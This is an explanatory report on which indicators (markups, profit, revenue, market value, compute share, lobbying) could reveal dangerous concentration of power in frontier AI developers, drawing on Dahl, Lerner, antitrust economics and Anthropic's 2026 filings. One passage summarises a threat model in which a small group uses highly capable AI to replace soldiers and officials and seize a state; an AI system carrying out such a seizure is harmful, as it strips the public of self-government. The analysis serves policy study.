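# Which indicators best reveal dangerous concentration of power in AI developers

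## What power means here and how it might be measured

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which businesses, governments and a great many private individuals use every day. Governments have long had laws to deal with companies that grow too strong, chiefly antitrust law, which protects competition among sellers. AI has revived the question of how much power is too much and made it harder to answer, because people who worry about AI companies worry about different things. Some expect high prices and few competitors. Others expect the companies to write their own rules. Still others think the danger lies in the AI itself, and in what its owners could do once it can replace the people whose cooperation they now need.

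A government that wants to act in time needs indicators, which are numbers or observable facts that stand in for something harder to see, as body temperature stands in for infection. A trigger is a measured condition that subjects any company meeting it to a legal duty or an investigation. Candidate indicators for AI include profit, markup, revenue, market value, share of computing power, and influence over the people who make the rules. Whether any of them would make a good trigger depends on how one defines power.

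### Power as a relation between people

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl turned this into something one could, in principle, calculate by defining A's power over B as the extent to which A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do".

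In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail Jones, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The amount of power is M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the response when A acts and p₂ is the probability when A does not. Here M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A polite request that leaves the chance at one in a hundred has an M of zero, even if Jones happens to read the book.

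The same calculation works with an AI company in Dahl's place and a legislature in Jones's. Suppose a bill fails 70 percent of the time when the company opposes it and 50 percent of the time when the company keeps quiet. The company's power over that bill is the difference, 0.2. But outsiders see only one bill, which the company either opposed or did not, so they have to infer how likely the bill was to fail in the other case.

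Dahl also separated the base of power (the resources A can draw on) from the means (what A does with them), the scope (which of B's actions A can affect) and the amount. A base is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. Most of the candidate indicators count bases, such as money and chips, rather than responses, such as a bill dying. On Dahl's account, comparing bases tells us about power only to the extent that we can infer responses from the comparison.

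Dahl also did not think the parts of power add up to a single score. He could get each of ten students to come to a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which had more power without some way to make the two relationships comparable. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues met the same difficulty in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), when they proposed a composite index for AI, meaning several measures put on one scale, weighted and added. They describe each relationship by a list of separate quantities and concede that the entries may not be comparable. They also recount two forms of power that Dahl's critics accused him of missing: keeping a matter off the agenda, and shaping what people want in the first place. Counting votes would miss the first form, because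 a bill that nobody dares to introduce never comes to a vote.

### Three kinds of power a company can hold

Market power is a seller's ability to charge more than cost, or offer worse terms than rivals would, without losing its customers. It harms customers, rivals and, less visibly, invention. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, gives the example of AT&T, whose American telephone monopoly paid for the research at Bell Labs. AT&T invented the answering machine but kept it off the market because it feared for its existing business. Market power can also become something like private law, because a provider's terms of service determine who may use a model, for what, and when an account closes. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, considers the risk highest where people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider,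 cannot see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. On this view, size is not wrongful in itself.

Political power is influence over governments and over the rules that bind the company. At the extreme it becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Kim and colleagues count money and expertise among the technology sector's bases for it. This weakens the public's ability to correct every other harm, because the company has won over the body that would break up a monopoly or impose a safety rule. Market power and political power also reinforce each other. In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales described a loop in which a dominant firm has money to spend on politics and a market position worth defending, and the political influence it gains then protects its market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain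 chokepoints, extends that argument to the inputs of AI.

The remaining kind of power is direct command of very capable AI, which lets a company get things done through systems it controls, without asking people who might refuse. Weber distinguished command from a monopolist's power. A big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel, but it has authority over them only if it can give orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. He also held that no ruler keeps a staff by pay and habit alone, and that every system of authority tries to cultivate a belief in its own legitimacy. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power, likewise argues that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. AI that surpassed top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of their work, removing the chance that people would refuse.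 The public could then lose self-government, a harm that lower prices cannot make up for.

A company's direct command of an AI becomes power in Dahl's sense only when the AI's work changes what other people do, because Dahl confined power to relations among people. Until then it is an ability to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* calls "power-to" and distinguishes from "power-over". The company must also be able to make its AI follow instructions reliably, which no developer can yet guarantee.

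*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. The coarser division into markets, rules and command has one practical advantage, since each part has its own harm for indicators to warn about.

### The developers and the chain beneath them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Five American ones matter most here: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, through its Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (Grok). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who uses the world's AI chips, covers all five. China also has frontier developers, but Epoch AI says it has not yet covered them because of how far its research has progressed and because it knows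 the American industry better.

The five developers have different corporate structures. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are part of much larger companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising, so the parent companies' accounts combine AI with many other activities. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. OpenAI and Anthropic are purely AI companies, but they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers.

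All five depend on a supply chain. Chip designers, chiefly Nvidia, supply specialised processors. Cloud companies put the processors into data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers use it to train and run models, and they or others turn the models into products, which reach customers through app stores, office software and phones. According to Epoch AI, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that concentration is higher further up the chain, away from the customer.

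A company's place in the AI supply chain determines who has leverage over whom. Google operates at every level, from its own chips to its own phone software, while Anthropic relies largely on outsiders for computing and distribution. Corrigan gives the best-known example of what a company may give up when it relies on others. In January 2023 OpenAI had a hugely popular product but could not easily afford to run it. Microsoft invested $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, licensed its models to Microsoft, and promised it 75 percent of profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon as well. A company can also depend on a direct rival. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX.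 Several competing models may therefore depend on the same few suppliers, even when customers have many models to choose from.

### Six things one could measure

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the financial measures. Suppose a company sells 100 million units of an AI service in a year at $10 each. Each extra unit costs $4 to supply, mostly for computing, and the company spends another $800 million on research and on training its next model.

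Suppose a company sells 100 million units at $10 each. Its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is $4, and it has $800 million in other costs. Its revenue, the total that customers pay, is $1 billion. Its markup is price divided by marginal cost, or 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Its profit is what remains after all costs, which here is a loss of $200 million ($1,000 million − $400 million − $800 million), so the company has a healthy markup but no profit. Its market value, the share price times the number of shares, could still be very large, because it reflects what investors will pay today for the profits they expect later.

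Compute means the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Because chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 units. A company's compute share is its compute divided by a total, which needs to be stated because the choice of total changes the share. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but about 28 percent of the compute used by the five developers.

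Lobbying and regulatory influence cover a company's efforts to shape law and policy and the results of those efforts. One can count lobbying spending, donations and hires of former officials. To tell whether these efforts changed a law, one also needs Dahl's missing probability, the chance that the law would have changed without them.

### Measuring a market instead of a company

All six measures describe one company. Antitrust agencies also need to describe a whole market, and for that they generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

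HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of firms' squared market shares. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller firms merged, it would rise to 5,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so three equal firms would score only about 3,333. A monopolist scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated (Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024).

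The HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder 2024), a teaching note, cites the 2020 testimony to Congress of Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of global retail, a very broadly defined market. Suppose the three firms above share their customers with many tiny foreign sellers who together make half of all sales. The three firms' shares fall to 25, 15 and 10 percent, and the HHI drops from 3,800 to about 950, though none of the three firms has changed. The HHI can also be calculated for shares of compute, with the same weakness.

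### Five tests for an indicator

1. Does the measure track the kind of power that people fear? A measure of market power could be excellent and still have no bearing on who commands the most capable AI. The link from base to response also needs an argument of its own in each case.

2. Does it move early? A leading indicator changes before the harm it should warn of. A lagging one confirms the harm afterwards, which is useful in court and of less use to a government that hoped to prevent it.

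3. Can outsiders observe it? This is a matter of degree. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, from which analysts can estimate its chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its machines, and its 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

4. Can a company game it? Once a number brings legal duties, companies have reason to keep the number down without giving up the power. Loose definitions make that easy. Cloud firms run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, for instance, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as ambiguous what should count as the developer's own compute. In OpenAI's case the cloud firms' share might add a quarter to the total, so a developer facing a limit could shift work across the line.

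5. What do false alarms and misses cost? A false alarm burdens a harmless company and wastes the regulator's time. It may also slow invention, since AT&T's monopoly profits did pay for Bell Labs. A miss leaves a dangerous company alone.

For the last test, let p be the probability, given what the indicator shows, that the company is dangerous. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and L the harm from a miss. Acting is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + L). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should act when the probability is above 10 percent, and if it does 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

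Nobody knows L precisely, but its rough size depends on the kind of power. Courts can undo some of the damage from market power, as when a 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its patents. Regulatory capture is harder to reverse, and a group that used AI to seize a state might never have to give it up. F depends largely on what the trigger sets off. A duty to file a report does little harm when it falls on the wrong company, so a government can attach it to a fairly crude indicator, but an order to break up a company needs a much more reliable one.

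## The case for markups and profits

A seller in a competitive market who charges far more than marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, will lose customers to someone cheaper. When a price stays well above marginal cost for years, something must be keeping customers from leaving or rivals from entering. Economists have treated that gap as a standard sign of market power since the 1930s. The markup also comes closer than the other candidates to what Dahl meant by power. Revenue and chips are resources a company could use, whereas the markup measures an effect the company already has on its customers, who pay more than they would if competition had pushed the price down to cost.

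### From price and cost to a formula

The economist Abba Lerner proposed the measure in *The Concept of Monopoly and the Measurement of Monopoly Power* (1934). The Lerner index is

L = (P − MC) ÷ P

where P is the price and MC the marginal cost. It is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as that cost becomes a negligible part of the price. It carries the same information as the markup, μ = P ÷ MC, because L = 1 − 1/μ. The hypothetical company with a markup of 2.5 has an index of 0.6.

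Lerner's index is also related to how readily customers leave when the price rises. A seller that raises its price by 1 percent gains 1 percent on everything it still sells but loses the margin, P − MC, on every sale that goes elsewhere. At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss, which happens when L = 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the percentage of sales lost to a 1 percent price rise. An index of 0.6 therefore implies that such a rise would drive away about 1.7 percent of sales, and an index of 0.1 implies 10 percent. This holds only if the seller has set its price to maximize its current profit.

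Outsiders cannot see a company's marginal cost, and its own managers may not know it. In 1988 Robert Hall found a way to estimate markups without observing marginal cost, and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski developed it for individual firms in *Markups and Firm-Level Export Status* (2012). Their production approach requires the company's accounts and an estimate of its technology. It uses a variable input, meaning one the company can quickly buy more or less of, such as materials.

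If the input costs w per unit, and one more unit of it yields m more units of output, then one more unit of output costs w ÷ m. The output elasticity θ is the percentage by which output grows when the company uses 1 percent more of the input, so θ = m × V ÷ Q, where V is the quantity of input and Q the quantity of output. Substituting for m gives MC = wV ÷ (θQ). Dividing the price by that gives

μ = θ × (PQ ÷ wV)

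The markup equals an input's output elasticity multiplied by the ratio of revenue to spending on that input. A bakery has an output elasticity of 0.8 if its output rises by 0.8 percent when it uses 1 percent more flour and labour. If it spends 80 percent of its revenue on them, its markup is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and it sells at marginal cost. If it spends only half its revenue on them, its markup is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6.

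De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger applied the formula to listed American companies in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020). *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports their estimate that the average price rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent above it later. The firms with the highest markups accounted for the increase, while the median firm's markup hardly changed. An industry average could therefore hide the companies an overseer is looking for.

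Simcha Barkai reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020). Pure profit is what remains after a business has paid its workers and given its investors the return they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Barkai estimated that return by multiplying the value of firms' capital by a required rate. Labour's and capital's shares of income had both fallen, so pure profit's share had risen. If machines had simply replaced workers, capital's share should have grown. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman objected in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019) that the method also produces very high profits in the 1960s and 1970s, and that its profit estimates move in the opposite direction to interest rates. They suspected that it mismeasures the cost of capital.

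### What critics found wrong

A company may earn high profits simply because it is better than its rivals, as Harold Demsetz argued in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973). He reasoned that if firms in concentrated industries earned more because they jointly kept prices high, the small firms there should have profited too, since they sold at the same prices. In American tax data, he found that large firms' returns rose with concentration but small firms' returns did not.

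The evidence since then is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence* cites Autor and colleagues (2020), who link rising concentration to business moving towards a few high-markup "superstar" firms, and Grullon and colleagues (2019), who found higher margins with no gain in efficiency. Demsetz's point probably matters more to an antitrust court, which cares how a company won its position, than to a government worried that anyone holds such a position. It still matters when choosing a remedy, because breaking up the most efficient producer could raise everyone's costs.

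In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* (1983), Franklin Fisher and John McGowan showed that companies whose investments all earn the same true return can report very different accounting returns, depending on how fast each company grows and when the income from each investment arrives. Fisher had testified for IBM in the government's monopoly case.

The same point applies to AI developers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and earns $1.5 billion from it the next year, after paying for the computing that serves customers. Suppose also that every later model returns 50 percent and that the developer triples its training budget each year. In the second year it earns $1.5 billion and spends $3 billion, so it reports a loss of $1.5 billion. In the third it earns $4.5 billion and spends $9 billion, so it reports a loss of $4.5 billion. If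 it then keeps the budget at $9 billion, it reports a profit of $4.5 billion in the fourth year. Each model still returns 50 percent, and the developer's hold over customers may not have changed.

Jeremy Edwards, John Kay and Colin Mayer argued in *The Economic Analysis of Accounting Profitability* (1987) that accounting profit can be informative over a limited period if the company's assets are valued properly at the start and end. For an AI developer, this would mean valuing its trained models, which may lose most of their value within a year.

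The production approach avoids that problem but has others. Chad Syverson warned in 2019 that markups estimated from company accounts rest on strong assumptions. A short calculation shows why some economists thought the American estimates were too large. A markup is price divided by marginal cost, which equals the ratio of price to average cost multiplied by the ratio of average cost to marginal cost. De Loecker and colleagues put the average profit rate at about 8 percent of sales, so price is about 1.09 times average cost. For the markup to be 1.61, average cost would have to be about 1.48 times marginal cost. That ratio is plausible for a company that trains AI models but less so for the American economy as a whole.

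James Traina suspected that the rise in markups depended on which costs were counted. De Loecker and colleagues had used the cost of goods sold, but companies had been shifting their spending towards marketing and management, which accountants record separately. When Traina included both kinds of cost in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), markups rose only modestly. De Loecker and colleagues argued in response that much of the spending on marketing and management is overhead, which does not grow with each sale and so does not belong in marginal cost. They added that their profit rate, which subtracts overhead, still rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent.

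*Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Steve Bond, Arshia Hashemi, Greg Kaplan and Piotr Zoch, 2021) identifies a worse problem. Estimating θ properly requires data on physical output, but most datasets contain only revenue. A company with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so using 1 percent more input raises its revenue by a smaller percentage than its output. If the company maximises profit, its revenue rises by θ ÷ μ percent. Revenue divided by input spending equals μ ÷ θ, so using θ ÷ μ in place of θ in the formula always gives exactly 1, whatever the true markup is.

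In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (2022), Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti tested revenue-based markup estimates using French manufacturing data that include prices and quantities. The estimates got the level of markups wrong but tracked differences between firms, and changes over time, fairly well. Much of the research that relies on revenue data is therefore still usable, but the estimates are less useful for setting a fixed legal threshold, which depends on the level.

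Studies of narrower markets have also had mixed results. Hendrik Döpper and colleagues used shoppers' responses to prices to estimate that markups on American packaged goods rose about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019, mostly because costs fell and prices did not. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu found that markups on cars sold in the United States had fallen since 1980. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle found that much of the apparent rise in manufacturing disappears once θ can differ between industries and over time. These results support the advice Steven Berry and colleagues gave economists in 2019 to study one industry at a time. We can't infer from an American average of 1.61 what markup an AI company has or should have.

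### One company, three results

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share sale prospectus it filed on October 26, gave outsiders their first detailed view of a specialist AI developer's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses on record, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) points out that the company also reported adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and $3.93 billion of cash from operations for the same six months.

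The gap comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $30, the note is worth $300. A company that carries the note at its current value then records the $200 increase in what it owes as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

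Anthropic's charge on such instruments was $72.4 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts a further $8.8 billion from similar accounting for agreements to buy notes. Investors on the other side record gains. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to its quarterly report, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's net income therefore fell sharply because investors had decided that the company was worth far more, which makes net income misleading as a sign of growing power.

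Adjusted operating income leaves out this charge, as well as pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts. With those last two costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. Its cash flow looks better, partly because pay in shares uses no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Whether one agrees depends largely on whether pay in shares counts as a cost, as it surely does for existing shareholders, whose stake it dilutes.

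The third-quarter results were no clearer. In an amendment of November 2, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching scheme. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The second quarter was the only one of the last seven in which it made an operating profit, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A legal trigger based on operating profit would therefore have applied to Anthropic in the second quarter but not in the third.

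### What was Anthropic's markup?

The production approach needs revenue and spending on a variable input, and for an AI company the obvious input is compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure, a ratio of 2.08. Nobody has published an estimate of θ for an AI developer, so the table shows two illustrative values, 0.5 and 0.8. The second-quarter ratio comes from Tully, the early 2025 figure from Parekh, and the figure for the third quarter of 2026 from Sacra, which compiles data on private companies. The ratio for the first quarter of 2026 uses compute spending calculated by subtracting the second-quarter amount from the half-year total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

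| Quarter | Revenue per $1 of compute | Markup if θ = 0.5 | Markup if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Q1 2026 | $1.40 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Q2 2026 | $2.08 | 1.04 | 1.66 |
| Q3 2026 | $1.72 | 0.86 | 1.38 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, Anthropic sold at roughly marginal cost in its best quarter and below it in the next. If it is 0.8, Anthropic's markup in its best quarter was slightly above the average that De Loecker and colleagues found for listed American companies. The same accounts are therefore consistent with either no market power or somewhat more than usual, depending on the elasticity, which nobody knows.

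Some of that compute is also probably not a variable input. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the compute bill includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests, which is why Sacra warns that the ratio is not a gross margin. Training costs the same however many people use the finished model, so it is a fixed cost in the textbook sense. If, for illustration, half of the second-quarter compute served customers, spending on the variable input would be $2.8 billion. Serving compute grows nearly in proportion to the number of requests, so θ would be close to 1 and the markup would be about 4.1.

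One can also argue that training is a running cost over a year, though not over a day, because a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model. Traina and De Loecker disagree over the same kind of question. In AI, the estimated markup is about 1 if training counts as a running cost and about 4 if it doesn't.

Even the cost of serving one more customer is hard to measure. Anthropic stated that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If it used short-term compute for its newest customers, its marginal cost was above its average cost, and the formula overstates the markup. If demand falls, the formula would understate the markup instead. Tully reports that about 70 percent of Anthropic's main infrastructure deals by value are non-cancellable, so a request that runs on idle machines would cost the company almost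 nothing extra.

Reported revenue also depends on accounting choices. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. A developer with an identical business that recorded only its own share would report less revenue, and so a lower ratio of revenue to compute.

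Prices may be better evidence here than any ratio. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers and that borrowed money covers the gap. All of this looks like competition, but it does not prove that markups are low. In Döpper's data, markups rose because costs fell faster than prices, and the cost of computing an AI answer has been falling too.

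### The other developers

OpenAI had not filed public accounts of this kind, but *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of that year on revenue of $4.3 billion. Its operating loss was $7.8 billion. Much of the remaining loss came from revaluing investors' convertible interests, so OpenAI's figures have the same distortion as Anthropic's accounts.

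Alphabet, Google's parent, earned an operating profit of about $129 billion on 2025 revenue of about $403 billion, a margin of 32 percent. Meta earned about $83 billion on $201 billion, or 41 percent. SpaceX's profit came from rockets and satellites. Reuters put it at about $8 billion for 2025, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. xAI, then a separate company, lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million, according to Bloomberg.

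Meta has the highest margin, followed by Alphabet, with the AI specialists far behind, but this ranking mostly reflects advertising. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under company-wide activities, separate from its search and cloud businesses, and Meta publishes no separate accounts for its AI lab, so outsiders can't calculate a margin on Gemini or on Meta's models. Both companies also offer much of their AI free to users inside a search page or a messaging app, and the Lerner index is undefined when the price is zero.

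The parent company's profit is still worth knowing because it helps show whether a developer depends on outside funding. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising for as long as they like without anyone's approval, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to fund them.

### Gaining power at a loss

A company may lose money because it is weak, or because it is charging less than cost to gain market power. Its low prices may win customers who build their work around its product and then find it hard to leave, so it can raise prices later. Meanwhile, its markup is low or below 1 even as its future market power grows. The Lerner index does not capture this growth, because the link between the index and customers' alternatives holds only for a seller that is maximising today's profit. When a company holds its price down on purpose, its markup reflects only the power it has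 used so far, and it may have much more.

A company running at a loss can also use investors' money to pay for the things that power rests on, such as chips, engineers and lobbyists. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh, while making an operating loss. By the end of September it had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Investors were paying for expected growth and a higher share price, which profit does not measure.

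But a company that needs outside money depends on its funders, as OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023. A developer with large fixed commitments and no profit has little room to refuse its funders or suppliers, however strong it looks to its customers. Persistent losses are therefore weak evidence for or against a developer's power, and a regulator would want to know who covers them and on what terms.

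### What a high markup would reveal

Suppose an overseer obtained good data and found that one developer had for several years charged four times what it cost to serve customers, while rivals offered models of similar quality. That would be strong evidence that customers could not easily leave, but it would not show that the company was overcharging relative to its total costs. If training and other overheads make average cost three times marginal cost, any markup below 3 loses money, so a rule against high markups would in effect stop companies from recovering what they spend on research. Sustained pure profit in Barkai's sense, which is what remains after training costs and a fair return to investors, would be better evidence of excess, but it is harder to calculate.

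Markups are also a late indicator. They tend to rise once customers already depend on a seller, so a government that waited for them to rise would act after the market had settled. They measure only power over customers. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would have no sales of it and so no markup, yet this might be exactly the case that concerns people who worry about who controls very capable AI. Markups don't reflect influence over regulation either, unless that influence protects a price.

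A markup threshold written into law would also be easy to dodge. A company can classify more of its compute as the cost of serving customers, bundle the AI with something else, or give large customers private discounts. Microsoft and OpenAI once attached consequences to a profit figure in a private contract, but two parties with access to the same books can do that more easily than a legislature can for a whole industry.

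Regulators could still make the measure much better by requiring developers to report, in confidence, the prices customers actually pay and what they spend on serving customers, separately from what they spend on training. This would cost a company little and would settle the largest uncertainty in the table above. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes using markups in roughly this way, as one indicator on a dashboard that also covers entry, innovation, changes in market position, customers' ability to switch, and access to strategic inputs. Aoki, who works at Japan's competition authority, would let the weights on the indicators vary between technologies and over time. That flexibility suits an investigator who can exercise judgment, but it is poorly suited to a statutory trigger because a company could not tell in advance whether it had crossed the line.

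## The case for revenue and market value

Markups don't measure how much money is involved. A pharmacy in a remote village may have a higher markup than Alphabet because its customers have nowhere else to go, but governments don't worry about it. An older tradition holds that the amount of money matters most, so a company can be dangerously large even if it charges everyone a fair price. Revenue and market value are the obvious ways to measure that size.

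### Bigness as a danger in itself

Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, gave this tradition its slogan, the "curse of bigness". He told a Senate committee in 1911 that a corporation can grow past the point of greatest efficiency and that, efficient or not, it may be "too large to be tolerated among the people who desire to be free". The evidence on efficiency has mostly gone against him, but his second claim does not depend on the first.

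The economist Corwin Edwards argued in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* (1955) that a company with enough money can outbid or outlast a smaller one in any market it enters, even where its share is tiny. Such a company is "in a position to hurt without being hurt". The HHI would not capture this because it measures concentration in one market at a time.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that courts had overlooked Amazon because they looked for high prices. Amazon kept prices low and reported little profit while it built the warehouses and marketplace that its rivals came to depend on. It could afford to sell below cost because investors rewarded it for growth. In such cases, sales and the share price rise for years before profit does.

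In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the law professor Tim Wu made the political argument that a few giant firms can agree on what they want from a government, and share the cost of getting it, more easily than hundreds of small ones can. Wu also argued that industrial concentration in Germany and Japan before the Second World War helped authoritarian governments take and hold power. Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and both had many other problems at the time.

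The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp objected in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019) that protecting small firms for their own sake makes customers pay more. American courts have also long refused to punish size alone, and the Supreme Court held in the US Steel case of 1920 that "the law does not make mere size an offense". Neither point rules out using size to decide which companies must file reports.

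Brandeis worried about large companies partly because so many people depended on one employer for their livelihoods. That concern does not fit AI developers well. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it filed its prospectus, fewer than many hospitals. It is large only in financial terms, so if its size is dangerous, the danger must come from what money can buy.

### The figures

Revenue is easier to prove in court than markups. Auditors check a company's annual revenue, and a listed company that misstates it risks prosecution. A court could establish whether a developer took in more than $50 billion last year without hearing from an economist, but it would need one to establish the developer's markups.

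The table gives recent figures for the five frontier developers or their parents. Anthropic's value starts from its offer price of $83 a share, which implied about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). The shares stood 45 percent higher on December 4 (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). Forlini also relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure for OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's value comes from a funding round that it was still trying to fill in December (Faisal, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026). Alphabet's revenue is from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and SpaceX's is from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Nolan gives SpaceX's value at its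 share sale. The values for Alphabet and Meta use their closing share prices at the end of 2025, before the autumn 2026 sell-off in AI stocks.

| Developer (parent) | Revenue | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | $127.6 billion, Q3 2026 | about $3.8 trillion, end of 2025 |
| Meta | $201 billion, full year 2025 | about $1.7 trillion, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion, Q3 2026 | about $2.2 trillion, December 4, 2026 |
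| OpenAI | about $50 billion annualised, end of November 2026 | $1.25 trillion, funding round open in December 2026 |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX) | $7.6 billion from AI, Q3 2026 | $1.77 trillion, June 2026 |

Some of this revenue is what one developer pays another for computing. Gerut attributes the growth in SpaceX's AI revenue to computing leases, the purchase of the coding-tool company Cursor, the Grok models and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX looks bigger in AI partly because a rival's models depend on its machines. The same is true of Google. Its cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Renting computing to rivals gives a developer a different kind of power from having popular models, and total revenue doesn't separate the two.

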